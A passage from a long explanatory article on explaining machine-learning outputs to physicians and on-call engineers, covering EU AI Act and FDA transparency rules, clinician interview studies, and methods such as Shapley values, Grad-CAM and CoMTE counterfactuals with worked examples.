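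In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Many systems will remain exempt after the relevant date, because a provider that has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before then can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system in 2029 could therefore receive one that has never had to comply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

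The Commission may also narrow the duties before they take effect. The amendment requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it can limit certain requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, because product law already gives equal or better protection.

The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amendment did not postpone it, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. But the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027, so a patient who invokes Article 86 before then may find that no system yet counts as high-risk.

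### Why most production computing is outside these rules

The FDA criteria concern only medicine, but the AI Act also covers, in Annex III, AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres. Whether a system used there falls under Annex III therefore depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. A system used only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

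The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from draft guidelines published in May 2026, before the amendment. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load are not. A model that warns an engineer about a memory leak is much more like the second group, because a leak may reboot a customer's virtual machine but does not normally injure anyone or damage property.

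Google's automatic cooling system is harder to classify as a safety component or not. It is meant to save energy, but a serious failure could overheat expensive equipment. A reason not to call it a safety component is that the data centre's separate control system enforces limits. The Commission gives a similar reason for excluding a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, where existing safety systems work independently of the AI.

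The draft is less consistent about systems that advise an operator. It excludes one that warns an electricity control centre of a coming outage, partly because the system does not act by itself and only gives the operator more to consider. But it includes one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. A developer would struggle to tell the two apart. The reasoning in the first example is also odd, because leaving the decision to a person helps exempt the system from rules meant to help that person oversee it.

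Under the AI Act, an on-call engineer therefore usually has no right to be told why a model flagged a machine. The employer decides what the warning must contain when it builds or buys the tool. Engineers have some influence where they control what the system may do. At Microsoft, for example, teams choose which programs RESIN may restart.

### A reviewable basis or the model's computation?

Under American law, software can give the "basis" of a recommendation without explaining what the model computed. In one example that FDA accepts, a program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full reports and points out the studies that best match the patient. The doctor can read them and form an independent view of the drugs without knowing exactly how the program searched. The studies are evidence about the treatment and would be just as useful if a colleague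 had found them.

There are often no such studies for a model that learned its rules from patient records. For such a model, FDA's request for the "key variables" missing from the mammogram program is the closest its recommendations come to asking for an explanation of the computation. A developer might supply these variables with a feature attribution, or build a model simple enough to read. FDA's recommendations do not include testing whether the variables shown drove the output.

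The European wording can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, a system is not "sufficiently transparent" if a hospital cannot make sense of a score without knowing what produced it, and the provider must add an explanation. On the looser reading, a calibrated probability with good instructions is enough. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, presents explainability techniques as tools that can help providers comply. The looser reading fits the text better, since Article 13 requires information on explanatory features only "where applicable" and Article 14 mentions only interpretation tools that are "available". The duties do not apply yet, so courts have not had to choose between the readings.

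Article 86 requires even less explanation of the computation. A hospital could tell a patient that a triage system had ranked them as less urgent, and that a nurse had agreed because their breathing and blood pressure were normal. This would cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining how the model arrived at its ranking.

Neither the FDA guidance nor these articles set a standard for faithfulness, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to be correct. A provider could therefore be in breach if it described an unreliable heat map as an exact record of the model's reasoning, though probably not if it described the heat map as a rough guide.

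## What operators need to know

Laws may require a basis that people can review or an output they can interpret, but physicians and engineers have specific questions. MYCIN's designers tried to anticipate every kind of question a doctor might type into the program.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two MYCIN commands, WHY and HOW. During a consultation, MYCIN asked the doctor for facts, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor typed WHY, the program explained the question by displaying the rule it was trying to apply, with the conditions it had already established and those it had not yet established. Typing WHY again showed what MYCIN would use the rule's conclusion for. If the doctor typed HOW to ask how the program had reached a conclusion, it listed the rules it had used or, if the doctor had supplied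 the fact, replied "You said so".

HOW therefore comes closest to what people now mean by "why this output?" Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had ruled out an organism, because the program recorded each rule it tried and why any of them failed. For example, one rule for the bacterium *Neisseria* requires a round organism, so it fails for a rod-shaped one. These answers were faithful because MYCIN used the same rules to reach its conclusions.

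In 1981, Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reported how 146 physicians rated 15 possible demands on an advice program, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians gave the highest average rating, 1.42, to the program's ability to explain its advice. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

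The ratings don't support a conclusion that strong. A physician can think perfection is unnecessary and still care more about accuracy than about explanations, and nobody in the survey had to choose between the two. The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a group of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors, 41 percent of whom replied.

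### A bank of questions

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) gives a longer list of questions, in nine categories. Six are based on what explanation methods can compute: how a model works overall, why it gave an output, why it did not give another, what would happen if an input changed, what would have to change to get a different output, and how much could change without affecting the output. The other three cover the training data, the output and the model's performance.

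They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about what users of their products ask, and collected 170 questions. Of these, 124 fitted the nine categories and 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means and other people's experience of the system.

These are designers' reports of what users ask, and all the designers worked for one company. Starting from what algorithms can compute also favours questions that algorithms can answer. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) instead let users' questions guide the choice of technique, and tried this on a model that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

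The table regroups these questions for someone who has to make a decision, using the respiratory failure model and the memory-leak classifier as examples.

| Question | Physician | On-call engineer | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | What raised the pneumonia score to 0.85? | Which of the 839 metrics pointed to a leak? | An explanation of the model |
| Why not another? | Why is the heart failure score low? | Why a leak and not one of the other five faults? | An explanation that compares the two outputs |
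| What would change it? | Would a normal temperature have lowered the score? | Which curves would have to look healthy? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How sure is it? | Do 85 in 100 patients with this score have pneumonia? | How often is a score of 0.30 a real leak? | The score, checked against past outcomes |
| What data was it built on? | Whose X-rays, and who labelled them? | Real leaks or injected ones? | Documentation |
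| Where does it fail? | Does it work with our new scanner? | Does it work after last week's software release? | Testing and monitoring |
| What should I do next? | Antibiotics, diuretics, both, or another test? | Restart, reboot or roll back the release? | Evidence about the patient or system, and the costs of each action |

An explanation of the model directly answers only the top three questions, and its answers describe only the model. The heart failure score may be low because the model failed to detect fluid in the lungs, and only an examination of the patient can show whether the fluid is there.

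### Why this output, and why not another?

The IBM designers often ranked the question "why" highest, and users of every product had asked it. Clinicians give it similar weight. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The clinicians wanted to know which features had driven a prediction so that they could compare these with their own judgement, and so that they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. To justify a decision, an explanation only has to be plausible, meaning that it convinces its reader, whether or not it describes what the model did.

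Clinicians mostly look for an explanation when the model disagrees with them. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that predicts when treatment will stop controlling the virus. One clinician would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses and reached a similar conclusion about senior clinicians. The Toronto interviews are weaker evidence for the same pattern, because the clinicians had to imagine an unexpected alarm.

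Reading explanations only when you disagree with the model saves time but can miss mistakes you share with it. Suppose a physician and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree about 32 patients, including 16 of the 20 the model gets wrong. But the same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both of them. If they share 10 mistakes, they disagree about only 20 patients, and the physician never reads an explanation for half of the model's mistakes.

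A surprised person usually has an alternative in mind, so "why?" often means "why not what I expected?" Several IBM designers complained that the available methods did not help answer this question. One had tried LIME, a feature-attribution method, on a model that forecasts clothing sales. LIME could show that a pair of trousers would sell badly because of the boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would sell better. Similarly, a heat map for pneumonia doesn't explain why the model gave heart failure a low score.

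Evidence from engineers is more limited. *Interpretable Online Log Analysis Using Large Language Models with Prompt Strategies* (2023) describes a tool that flags unusual log entries and gives a written rationale for each. Practitioners who tried it said the explanations helped them judge sooner whether an anomaly was credible. Their feedback covers only this tool and does not show what engineers in general expect from such detectors.

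Log detectors often still return only a score or a label (*LogSemFuse*, 2026), which gives engineers little to judge by. A typical detector first replaces each log line with a code for its type of message. It does not translate its result back into the original wording, which might mean something to an engineer.

### What would change it?

The IBM designers recalled only three user questions of this kind. That count may be a poor measure of how useful the answers would be, because few commercial products offered such answers and people rarely ask for a feature they have never seen.

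Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, studied explanations of a model that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They showed each of 39 nurses and physicians feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and rules for the same five patients. Afterwards, 18 of the 39 wanted to see more than one type together. Of those 18, 15 included counterfactuals in their choice and 15 included attributions.

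The counterfactuals came from CoMTE, a method Ates and colleagues developed for supercomputer metrics. In one example, the model would not have ranked the patient among the riskiest 5 percent if heart rate, breathing rate and delivered oxygen had been lower and blood pressure higher. This describes the model correctly but would be dangerous as advice. Patients receive extra oxygen because they are ill, so turning it down could lower the predicted risk while harming the patient.

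An engineer faces a milder version of the same problem. Replacing two memory-allocation curves with healthy ones would change the classifier's output, but the engineer can't replace the curves of a running machine. The engineer has to change the program that produces them, and the counterfactual doesn't identify what to change.

### How sure is it?

IBM's designers repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because users didn't know what to do with them. Clinicians were more interested in them. Those in Toronto regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, and six of the 14 people Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted to see how certain a prediction was or how it might be biased. The two views are compatible because a score of 0.60 is of little use to someone unless they have a threshold for acting.

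The score itself can also be uncertain. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that showed each probability as a violin plot, a shape that is widest at the values most likely under the model. The psychologists felt this matched the ambiguity they expected in such decisions.

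Suppose the probability of a leak is 0.60, and an engineer should reboot the node if the probability is above 0.50. The model's estimates might range from 0.55 to 0.65, or from 0.20 to 0.95. If the engineer must act now, the range makes no difference, because the average loss from each choice depends only on the 0.60. If a few more minutes of telemetry could show whether there is a leak, the wider range is a reason to wait.

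Some of the Toronto clinicians suggested reducing alarms by showing a prediction only when the model is very certain. If developers did this by hiding low scores, physicians could miss predictions they should act on. For example, a physician who should give antibiotics at any probability above 0.10 needs to see a score of 0.20.

Explaining how the model reached its score provides none of these answers. A heat map may look equally convincing whether 60 or 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.60 have pneumonia. Finding out which requires comparing many past scores with what happened to the patients.

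### What data was it built on?

According to the IBM designers, people ask about training data mainly when they start using a system. They want to know how large the sample was, whether it left out important groups and whether the model would work in a new setting. Documentation can answer these questions. An engineer who learns that the leak classifier's training examples were all injected faults has good reason to be cautious about its output for a slow leak from a faulty software release.

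Clinicians also ask about the individual patient's data. In the HIV study, one participant saw an entry for injection drug use in 2022 and wondered when someone had last updated it. Staff also looked for facts that the tool lacked, especially housing, insurance and family support. For example, a homeless patient may have nowhere to receive medication, even if the latest laboratory results are good.

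A feature attribution can't by itself reveal that the model lacks an input such as housing, because it divides credit only among the inputs the model has. Clinicians would have to notice that housing was missing from the attribution. They would also need to know whether the model never received it or gave it too little weight for it to appear. A full list of inputs, with the date of each value, would show whether housing was among them.

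### Where does it fail?

Users asked IBM's designers what kinds of mistakes a model made and whether it was good enough for a particular purpose. Yet the designers repeatedly ranked performance information at the bottom, partly because users can't learn either of these things from a single accuracy figure. The Toronto clinicians would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it did worse, for example because it lacked part of a patient's history.

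They also expected to learn a model's limits by using it. But personal experience is a poor guide to uncommon mistakes. A model that is wrong 10 percent of the time has about a one in eight chance of getting 20 cases in a row right (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A physician might reasonably start to trust it after such a run, and would learn even less if patients moved to another ward before anyone established the diagnosis.

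The Danish psychologists asked for continuing evaluation data, which is a better remedy. A hospital can count the model's mistakes across thousands of patients and separate them by scanner, age group or ward. Explanations can suggest where to look, but a single explanation doesn't show how often the model fails or for which patients.

### What should I do next?

One of the HIV clinicians told Wu and colleagues, "I need something to intervene on." The clinician could already judge the risk from the amount of virus in the patient's blood. Several participants hoped an explanation would identify what to fix. For example, if homelessness made up 15 percentage points of a 67 percent risk, a social worker could try to find the patient housing.

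If a feature attribution assigns 15 points of a patient's predicted risk to homelessness, it describes how much the model's prediction depends on homelessness. It doesn't show that housing the patient would lower the risk by 15 points, because homelessness may also stand in for poverty or illness that housing wouldn't fix. A clinician could still treat the attribution as a reminder to ask about housing, which is worth doing for other reasons.

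Engineers' wishes have even less to do with the model. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 860 Microsoft developers, of whom 101 gave substantive answers about infrastructure and operations. Three language models sorted the answers into themes that researchers had checked. The most common wish, from 41 percent of the 101, was for help tuning alerts and getting oriented in an incident. Developers wanted a short brief with related logs, signals from neighbouring components, recent changes and similar past incidents. The proposed brief would also list likely causes and remaining unknowns.

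Nearly everything in such a brief is evidence about the failing system. Knowing that memory use began to climb ten minutes after a new release helps an engineer decide whether to roll the release back, even if nobody can explain why a classifier raised the alarm. The list of memory requests that RESIN attaches to its tickets is useful for the same reason. Developers also insist that the assistant may read production systems but must not change them without human oversight.

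Some developers did want to understand the model. One respondent, writing about software quality, thought AI should not evaluate risk at all because people can't understand how it reaches its output. That objection concerns a judgement the developer would have to take on trust, whereas an engineer can check a log entry or a recent change directly.

### What people ask for and what helps them

Most of these studies record opinions, often about imagined alarms or mock-ups. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most at first and less as clinicians gain confidence in a tool. That is plausible, but none of the 14 participants had used an AI-driven decision-support tool at work, so they were predicting how their needs would change.

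The same participants were not very concerned when two explanation methods gave different reasons for one alert, as long as the alert was accurate. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But both test scenarios used correct alerts, so the study could not show how participants would react to conflicting reasons for a false one. On a real ward, a nurse doesn't know in advance whether an alert is correct, and conflicting reasons might be the only visible sign that it is wrong.

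People can also prefer explanations that leave out too much. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of the 39 participants preferred a short list of the most important features to a complete one. A short list suits a busy ward and works well if a few features dominate. But when SHAP attributed a memory leak almost evenly to 187 features, a list of the top five would have left out most of the explanation.

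Brown and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinion. Before and after each explanation, participants ranked the five features they thought best showed the patient was at high risk. Attributions changed an average of 0.81 rankings, rules 0.68 and counterfactuals 0.54. Attributions also scored highest on self-reported trust, averaging 0.54 on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules.

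But nobody checked whether the new rankings were better than the old ones. An expert had also confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, as the model predicted, so greater trust was appropriate in every case. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations led to worse decisions when the prediction was wrong, but they could not have detected this effect with their five cases.

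## How the explanations are computed

Each kind of explanation is calculated differently, and the calculation determines what an operator can learn from the explanation. Many methods only require running the model. They change the inputs, record how the output changes and summarise the results. Heat maps also use numbers from inside the model, while a written rationale may involve no measurement of the model.

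### Shapley values

A feature attribution compares the model's output for this patient with its output for a reference case, and divides the difference among the inputs. Dividing it is hard when inputs reinforce each other. Suppose a model puts the risk of needing intensive care at 10 percent with neither of two findings, 30 percent with high lactate alone, 20 percent with a fast pulse alone and 60 percent with both. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.) For a patient with both findings, high lactate adds 20 points if it enters the calculation before the fast pulse, but 40 if it enters after.

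In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players in a game. Each player receives the average of what they add over every order in which the players could join. With the two findings as players, the calculation is:

| Order of entry | Lactate adds | Pulse adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then pulse | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Pulse, then lactate | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
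| Average | 30 | 20 |

Lactate accounts for 30 percentage points of the rise from 10 to 60 percent, and pulse accounts for the other 20. The physician usually sees these shares as bars of different lengths.

For *n* inputs, let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The share of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

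The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, this proportion is always one half. The second bracket is what *i* adds to *S*.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this formula and showed that it is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

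Even so, one number per input doesn't show how the inputs interact. The pulse finding alone would add 10 points, and the other finding alone would add 20. Having both adds another 20, which the formula splits equally, so the pulse gets 20 points in total. A physician who sees that number might expect the model's estimate to drop to 40 percent without the pulse finding, but it would drop to 30.

The number of sets doubles with every added input, so the 326 yes-or-no features in the respiratory failure model give about 10^98 sets. Software therefore estimates the shares. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. LIME also fits a linear model to altered copies of the case, but it sets the weights by rule of thumb, so its shares may not add up to the output.

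### What it means for an input to be missing

Most models can't run with missing inputs, so computing *v*(*S*) requires filling in the unknown ones. A program can draw the missing values at random from other patients, or only from patients who resemble this one in the known inputs. The two methods agree in general only if the inputs are statistically independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution depends on choices like this one.

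Suppose a record contains two blood pressure readings that are always identical, and the model uses only the first. If the program fills in values at random, the second reading gets no credit, because changing it never changes the output. If the program uses only matching patients, the readings share the credit equally, because knowing either one reveals the other. The random method therefore credits only values the model uses, while the matching method also credits values that carry related information. A physician can't tell from the bars which method produced them.

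Filling in values at random can also create impossible cases. Ates and colleagues point out that a program run can end up with a 75th percentile below its 50th percentile for the same metric. A model's output for such a run is a poor guide to its output for real runs.

Even for the same model and patient, the explanation also depends on the reference group. Suppose the predicted risk rises by 2 points for each unit of lactate, and the patient's lactate is 5. If the reference group is ward patients, who average 1, lactate contributes 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 points. If it is intensive-care patients, who average 4, lactate contributes 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 points.

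These choices help explain why methods disagree. In a study cited by Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. When two methods ranked the features for the same prediction, the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

### Why an attribution is not a cause

A correctly calculated attribution can still mislead anyone who reads it as a statement about the world. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In the paper's simplified model, 15 percent of patients have diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10.

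Suppose the reading is 125. After a breakfast with 30 grams of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 97 without diabetes and 137 with it, so the probability of diabetes is 81 percent. After 60 grams, the expected readings are 109 and 149, and the probability falls to 3 percent because the bigger breakfast accounts for more of the reading.

A large breakfast therefore gets a negative Shapley value. A good model should use breakfast this way, but eating more carbohydrate does not protect anyone from diabetes. Similarly, in a memory-leak classifier, a job that loads a large dataset might get a negative value because it accounts for the high memory use. Starting more such jobs would not prevent leaks.

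Martin and Haufe propose a modified Shapley value that treats the other inputs as if someone had set them rather than observed them, so breakfast gets no credit. But the method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and data alone generally can't provide one. Such a diagram is easy to draw for two inputs, but drawing one for 326 would require substantial research.

### Heat maps

Many image-reading networks contain convolutional layers, which scan an image for visual patterns. For each pattern, the layer produces a grid of numbers that are high where the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), turns the grids from the last such layer into a heat map:

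1. Choose an output, such as the pneumonia score.
2. For each cell of each grid, calculate the gradient, meaning how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients across each grid to get one weight per grid.
4. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together, cell by cell.
5. Set negative totals to zero, stretch the result to the size of the image and colour it.

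The weight αₖ of grid *A*ₖ is the average of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ over the grid's cells, where *y* is the score. The map is max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ).

Suppose there are two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears bright. A cell with values of 1 and 6 gets −0.7, which the method sets to zero. The second cell lowered the model's score for pneumonia, but on the map it looks the same as a cell that had no effect, so a physician can't use the map to find evidence that counted against the diagnosis.

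The maps are also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last grids had 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide, much wider than a small nodule. The researchers also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in everyday photographs. For one network, 56.5 percent of attempts failed. The label was wrong in 30.4 percent of the photographs, and in another 26.1 percent the label was right but the box was badly placed. In those cases, the map may have been too coarse, or the network may have relied on the background.

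A heat map for the respiratory failure model would not show what the model responded to within a region, and it would leave out the 326 features from the patient's record. A pneumonia score of 0.85 could depend more on a fever than on anything in the X-ray.

### Additive models

An additive model is one kind of model that people can read directly. It has a separate curve for each input. The model takes a value from each curve, adds these values to a constant and converts the total into a probability with a fixed formula. The person deciding can see each curve and where a patient falls on it. Rudin's five-question score for the risk of re-arrest is a simple example, in which each curve is a single step of one point.

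Simple addition cannot represent every interaction between inputs. Such models usually add on a scale where addition amounts to multiplying the odds. In the lactate example, the odds with neither finding are 1 to 9. High lactate alone multiplies them by 3.86, and a fast pulse alone by 2.25. With both, the model would give odds of 0.96 to 1, or a risk of 49 percent, but the correct risk is 60 percent. Developers can fix this by adding a term for the pair, which an operator can read as a small grid. An operator can manage a few such grids, but 326 inputs form 52,975 pairs, which is too many to read.

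A readable model is no more causal than any other model. Martin and Haufe note that earlier studies found the breakfast problem in the weights of linear models and in additive models. The physician would see a curve on which the risk of diabetes falls as breakfast gets bigger, and would have to know why it falls.

### Similar cases

To find similar cases, a program typically uses a network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then returns the past cases whose lists are closest to the new image's list. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) describes such a search tool for pathologists, who compare a new tissue sample with images from past patients. The closest images may not be the medically relevant ones. For example, two samples could match because of their dye when the pathologist cares about the shape of the cells.

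The researchers added tools that let pathologists indicate which kind of similarity mattered. In two evaluations, these tools made the retrieved images more useful for diagnosis and increased trust in the algorithm. Diagnostic accuracy did not fall, but no gain was reported, so the increase in trust is a mixed result. However, the pathologists also used the tools to probe the algorithm and to separate its mistakes from their own.

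Images from such a search are evidence about the patient, much like pictures in a textbook. To explain a classifier's output, the program has to measure similarity using the classifier's internal numbers, so that it returns cases the classifier treats alike. The physician must still work out what those cases have in common.

### Written rationales

A large language model writes a rationale one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on the text so far. The same model may also give the verdict. If the verdict comes first, the written reasons can't have contributed to it. If the reasons come first, the verdict may depend on them, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

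Another method uses a separate language model to turn a classifier's output into sentences. The language model's only information about the classifier's calculation is what its instructions contain, perhaps a list of Shapley values. Given "lactate: 30 points", it might write that the patient's lactate is high because of an infection, although the classifier did not calculate the cause. The resulting explanation is easy for the operator to read, but it is not linked to the calculation by construction, as a Shapley value or a heat map is.

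### Explaining hundreds of curves

Ates and colleagues explained a supercomputer classifier that first reduces each of 839 metrics to 11 statistics, such as the mean and the 75th percentile. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then classifies the resulting 9,229 numbers. The forest has 100 trees and more than 50,000 branching points and endpoints, so nobody can directly follow how it reaches a result.

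An attribution divides credit among the statistics rather than the curves. It might show that the 75th percentile of one memory counter was 5,127, but not whether that is high. The engineer may have to look up what the counter measures, which can vary with the processor. A similar past run is no easier to use, because the engineer would have to compare 839 pairs of curves.

Readable models did no better on this data. Ates and colleagues tried CORELS, a program that learns short lists of if-then rules. Training took more than 24 hours, and the resulting list labelled every window healthy. Decision trees became too complex to read.

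### Swapping in curves from a healthy run

The group's own method, CoMTE, finds a few metrics whose curves, if replaced, would change the classification. The replacement curves come from a real run in the training data. If *x* is the window to explain and *d* is the comparison run, the modified window is

*x*′ = (*I* − *A*)*x* + *Ad*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *A* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each metric to replace and a 0 for each metric to keep. The method looks for a comparison run and a set of metrics that make the following loss small:

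*L* = [max(0, 0.95 − *p*)]² + λ max(0, *k* − 3)

In this formula, *p* is the model's probability for the desired class after the swap, *k* is the number of replaced metrics and λ is the penalty for each metric beyond three. The target is 0.95 because the model usually can't reach a probability of 1 and aiming higher hardly changes the explanation. Psychological research on explanations led the researchers to aim for three metrics, but some difficult cases need up to ten.

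The search works as follows:

1. Choose the desired class, such as "healthy".
2. Find the training runs most similar to *x* that belong to this class and that the model classifies correctly. The user decides how many to try.
3. For one of these runs, try replacing each metric's whole curve in turn, and keep the replacement that raises *p* most.
4. Repeat with the remaining metrics until *p* reaches 0.95.
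5. Do the same for the other comparison runs and return the result with the smallest loss.

With 839 metrics, the step-by-step search takes 839 + 838 = 1,677 trial replacements for each comparison run to find a two-metric explanation. A faster version starts with a random set of metrics, makes small random changes and keeps those that do not increase the loss. It restarts several times to avoid getting stuck, and uses the step-by-step search if it finds no explanation.

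Because the replacement curves all come from one real run on the same system, they respect physical limits that invented curves might break, such as the maximum rate of a processor counter. An engineer can also open the comparison run's logs. If the model gives the comparison run a probability of at least 0.95, a solution must exist, because replacing every curve turns *x* into that run.

The search may miss the smallest set. Ates and colleagues proved that finding the best explanation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the number of metrics grows. Their proof uses the hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest items that include at least one from each of many groups. A forest can have one tree per group, with each tree voting "healthy" if at least one metric in its group has a healthy curve. The smallest swap that makes every tree vote "healthy"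 is then also the smallest hitting set. Checking all sets of three among 839 metrics would take about 98 million trials.

### The memory leak and a missed network fault

In the memory-leak case, replacing two curves was enough, so the engineer sees two charts, each with the node's own curve and its healthy replacement. The first shows memory pages allocated per second, and the leaking node's curve has frequent, regular allocations. The second shows the number of successful allocations of "huge" pages, which are large continuous blocks of memory.

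The first chart fits a memory leak, but the second is suspicious. A leak doesn't always produce huge pages, and requests for huge pages may fail on a machine whose free memory is broken into small pieces. Ates and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few such machines, probably because all the test programs were short. A classifier that relied on the counter in the second chart could miss leaks on machines that had been running for months.

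The same method can explain why a model missed a fault. One model labelled a run healthy although the researchers had injected a network fault. The explanation replaced the curves of six network counters with curves that showed more traffic, so the fault had been too mild for the model to flag. All six had to change because the model had learned that they normally rise and fall together.

A counterfactual explanation shows one change that would be enough to alter the model's output, but there may be many others. CoMTE also replaces a metric's entire curve, so it doesn't identify when something went wrong. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of such methods, lists this coarse timing as CoMTE's typical limitation.

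### The same method on heart traces

*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity from 12 leads. The program had to replace an average of 2.93 segments to make the model classify an abnormal trace as normal. Seven cardiology clinicians gave the explanations an average rating of 3.69 out of 5, where 4 meant "helpful". One of the raters was also an author of the paper. The model had classified all the traces correctly, so the ratings don't show how useful the explanations are when the model is wrong.

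The failures are more informative. In two explanations for an abnormally slow heartbeat, the supposedly normal trace still had a rate of about 50 beats per minute, which is too slow to be normal. The clinicians found these explanations misleading, and Li and colleagues partly blame inconsistent labels in the training data. But the model did classify those traces as normal, so the explanations accurately showed the model's boundary between normal and abnormal, even though they misrepresented a healthy heart.

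Other failures came from borrowing segments from a different patient. One replacement removed signs of a conduction fault but introduced signs of another. In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) generate new curves instead and report that these are more plausible, though they tested the method on hand gestures and handwriting. CoMTE is also slow because it starts a new search for every case. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) trains a network once, then produces each explanation in a single step. The paper tests this method on 13 benchmark datasets and leaves broader work on many simultaneous curves for later.

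### Prodigy on a working supercomputer

Faults are rare on live systems, and engineers seldom have time to label them. Aksar, Sencan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the model in *Prodigy* almost entirely on healthy runs. The model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs runs similar to the healthy ones well and unusual runs badly. Prodigy flags a node if the reconstruction error exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on healthy training runs.

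Aksar and colleagues deployed Prodigy on Eclipse, a 1,488-node supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories. An engineer enters a job number on a dashboard and sees whether each of the job's nodes looks healthy or anomalous. For the anomalous nodes, the dashboard also shows a CoMTE explanation. They chose CoMTE because attribution methods don't determine how many features an explanation needs.

In one test, the researchers injected a memory leak, and the explanation contained two metrics. Free memory fell steadily on the anomalous nodes and stayed mostly flat on healthy ones, as an engineer would expect. The other metric, which they link to moving memory pages to and from disk, was higher than normal on some anomalous nodes and lower on others. An engineer who investigated that metric first could be misled and waste time.

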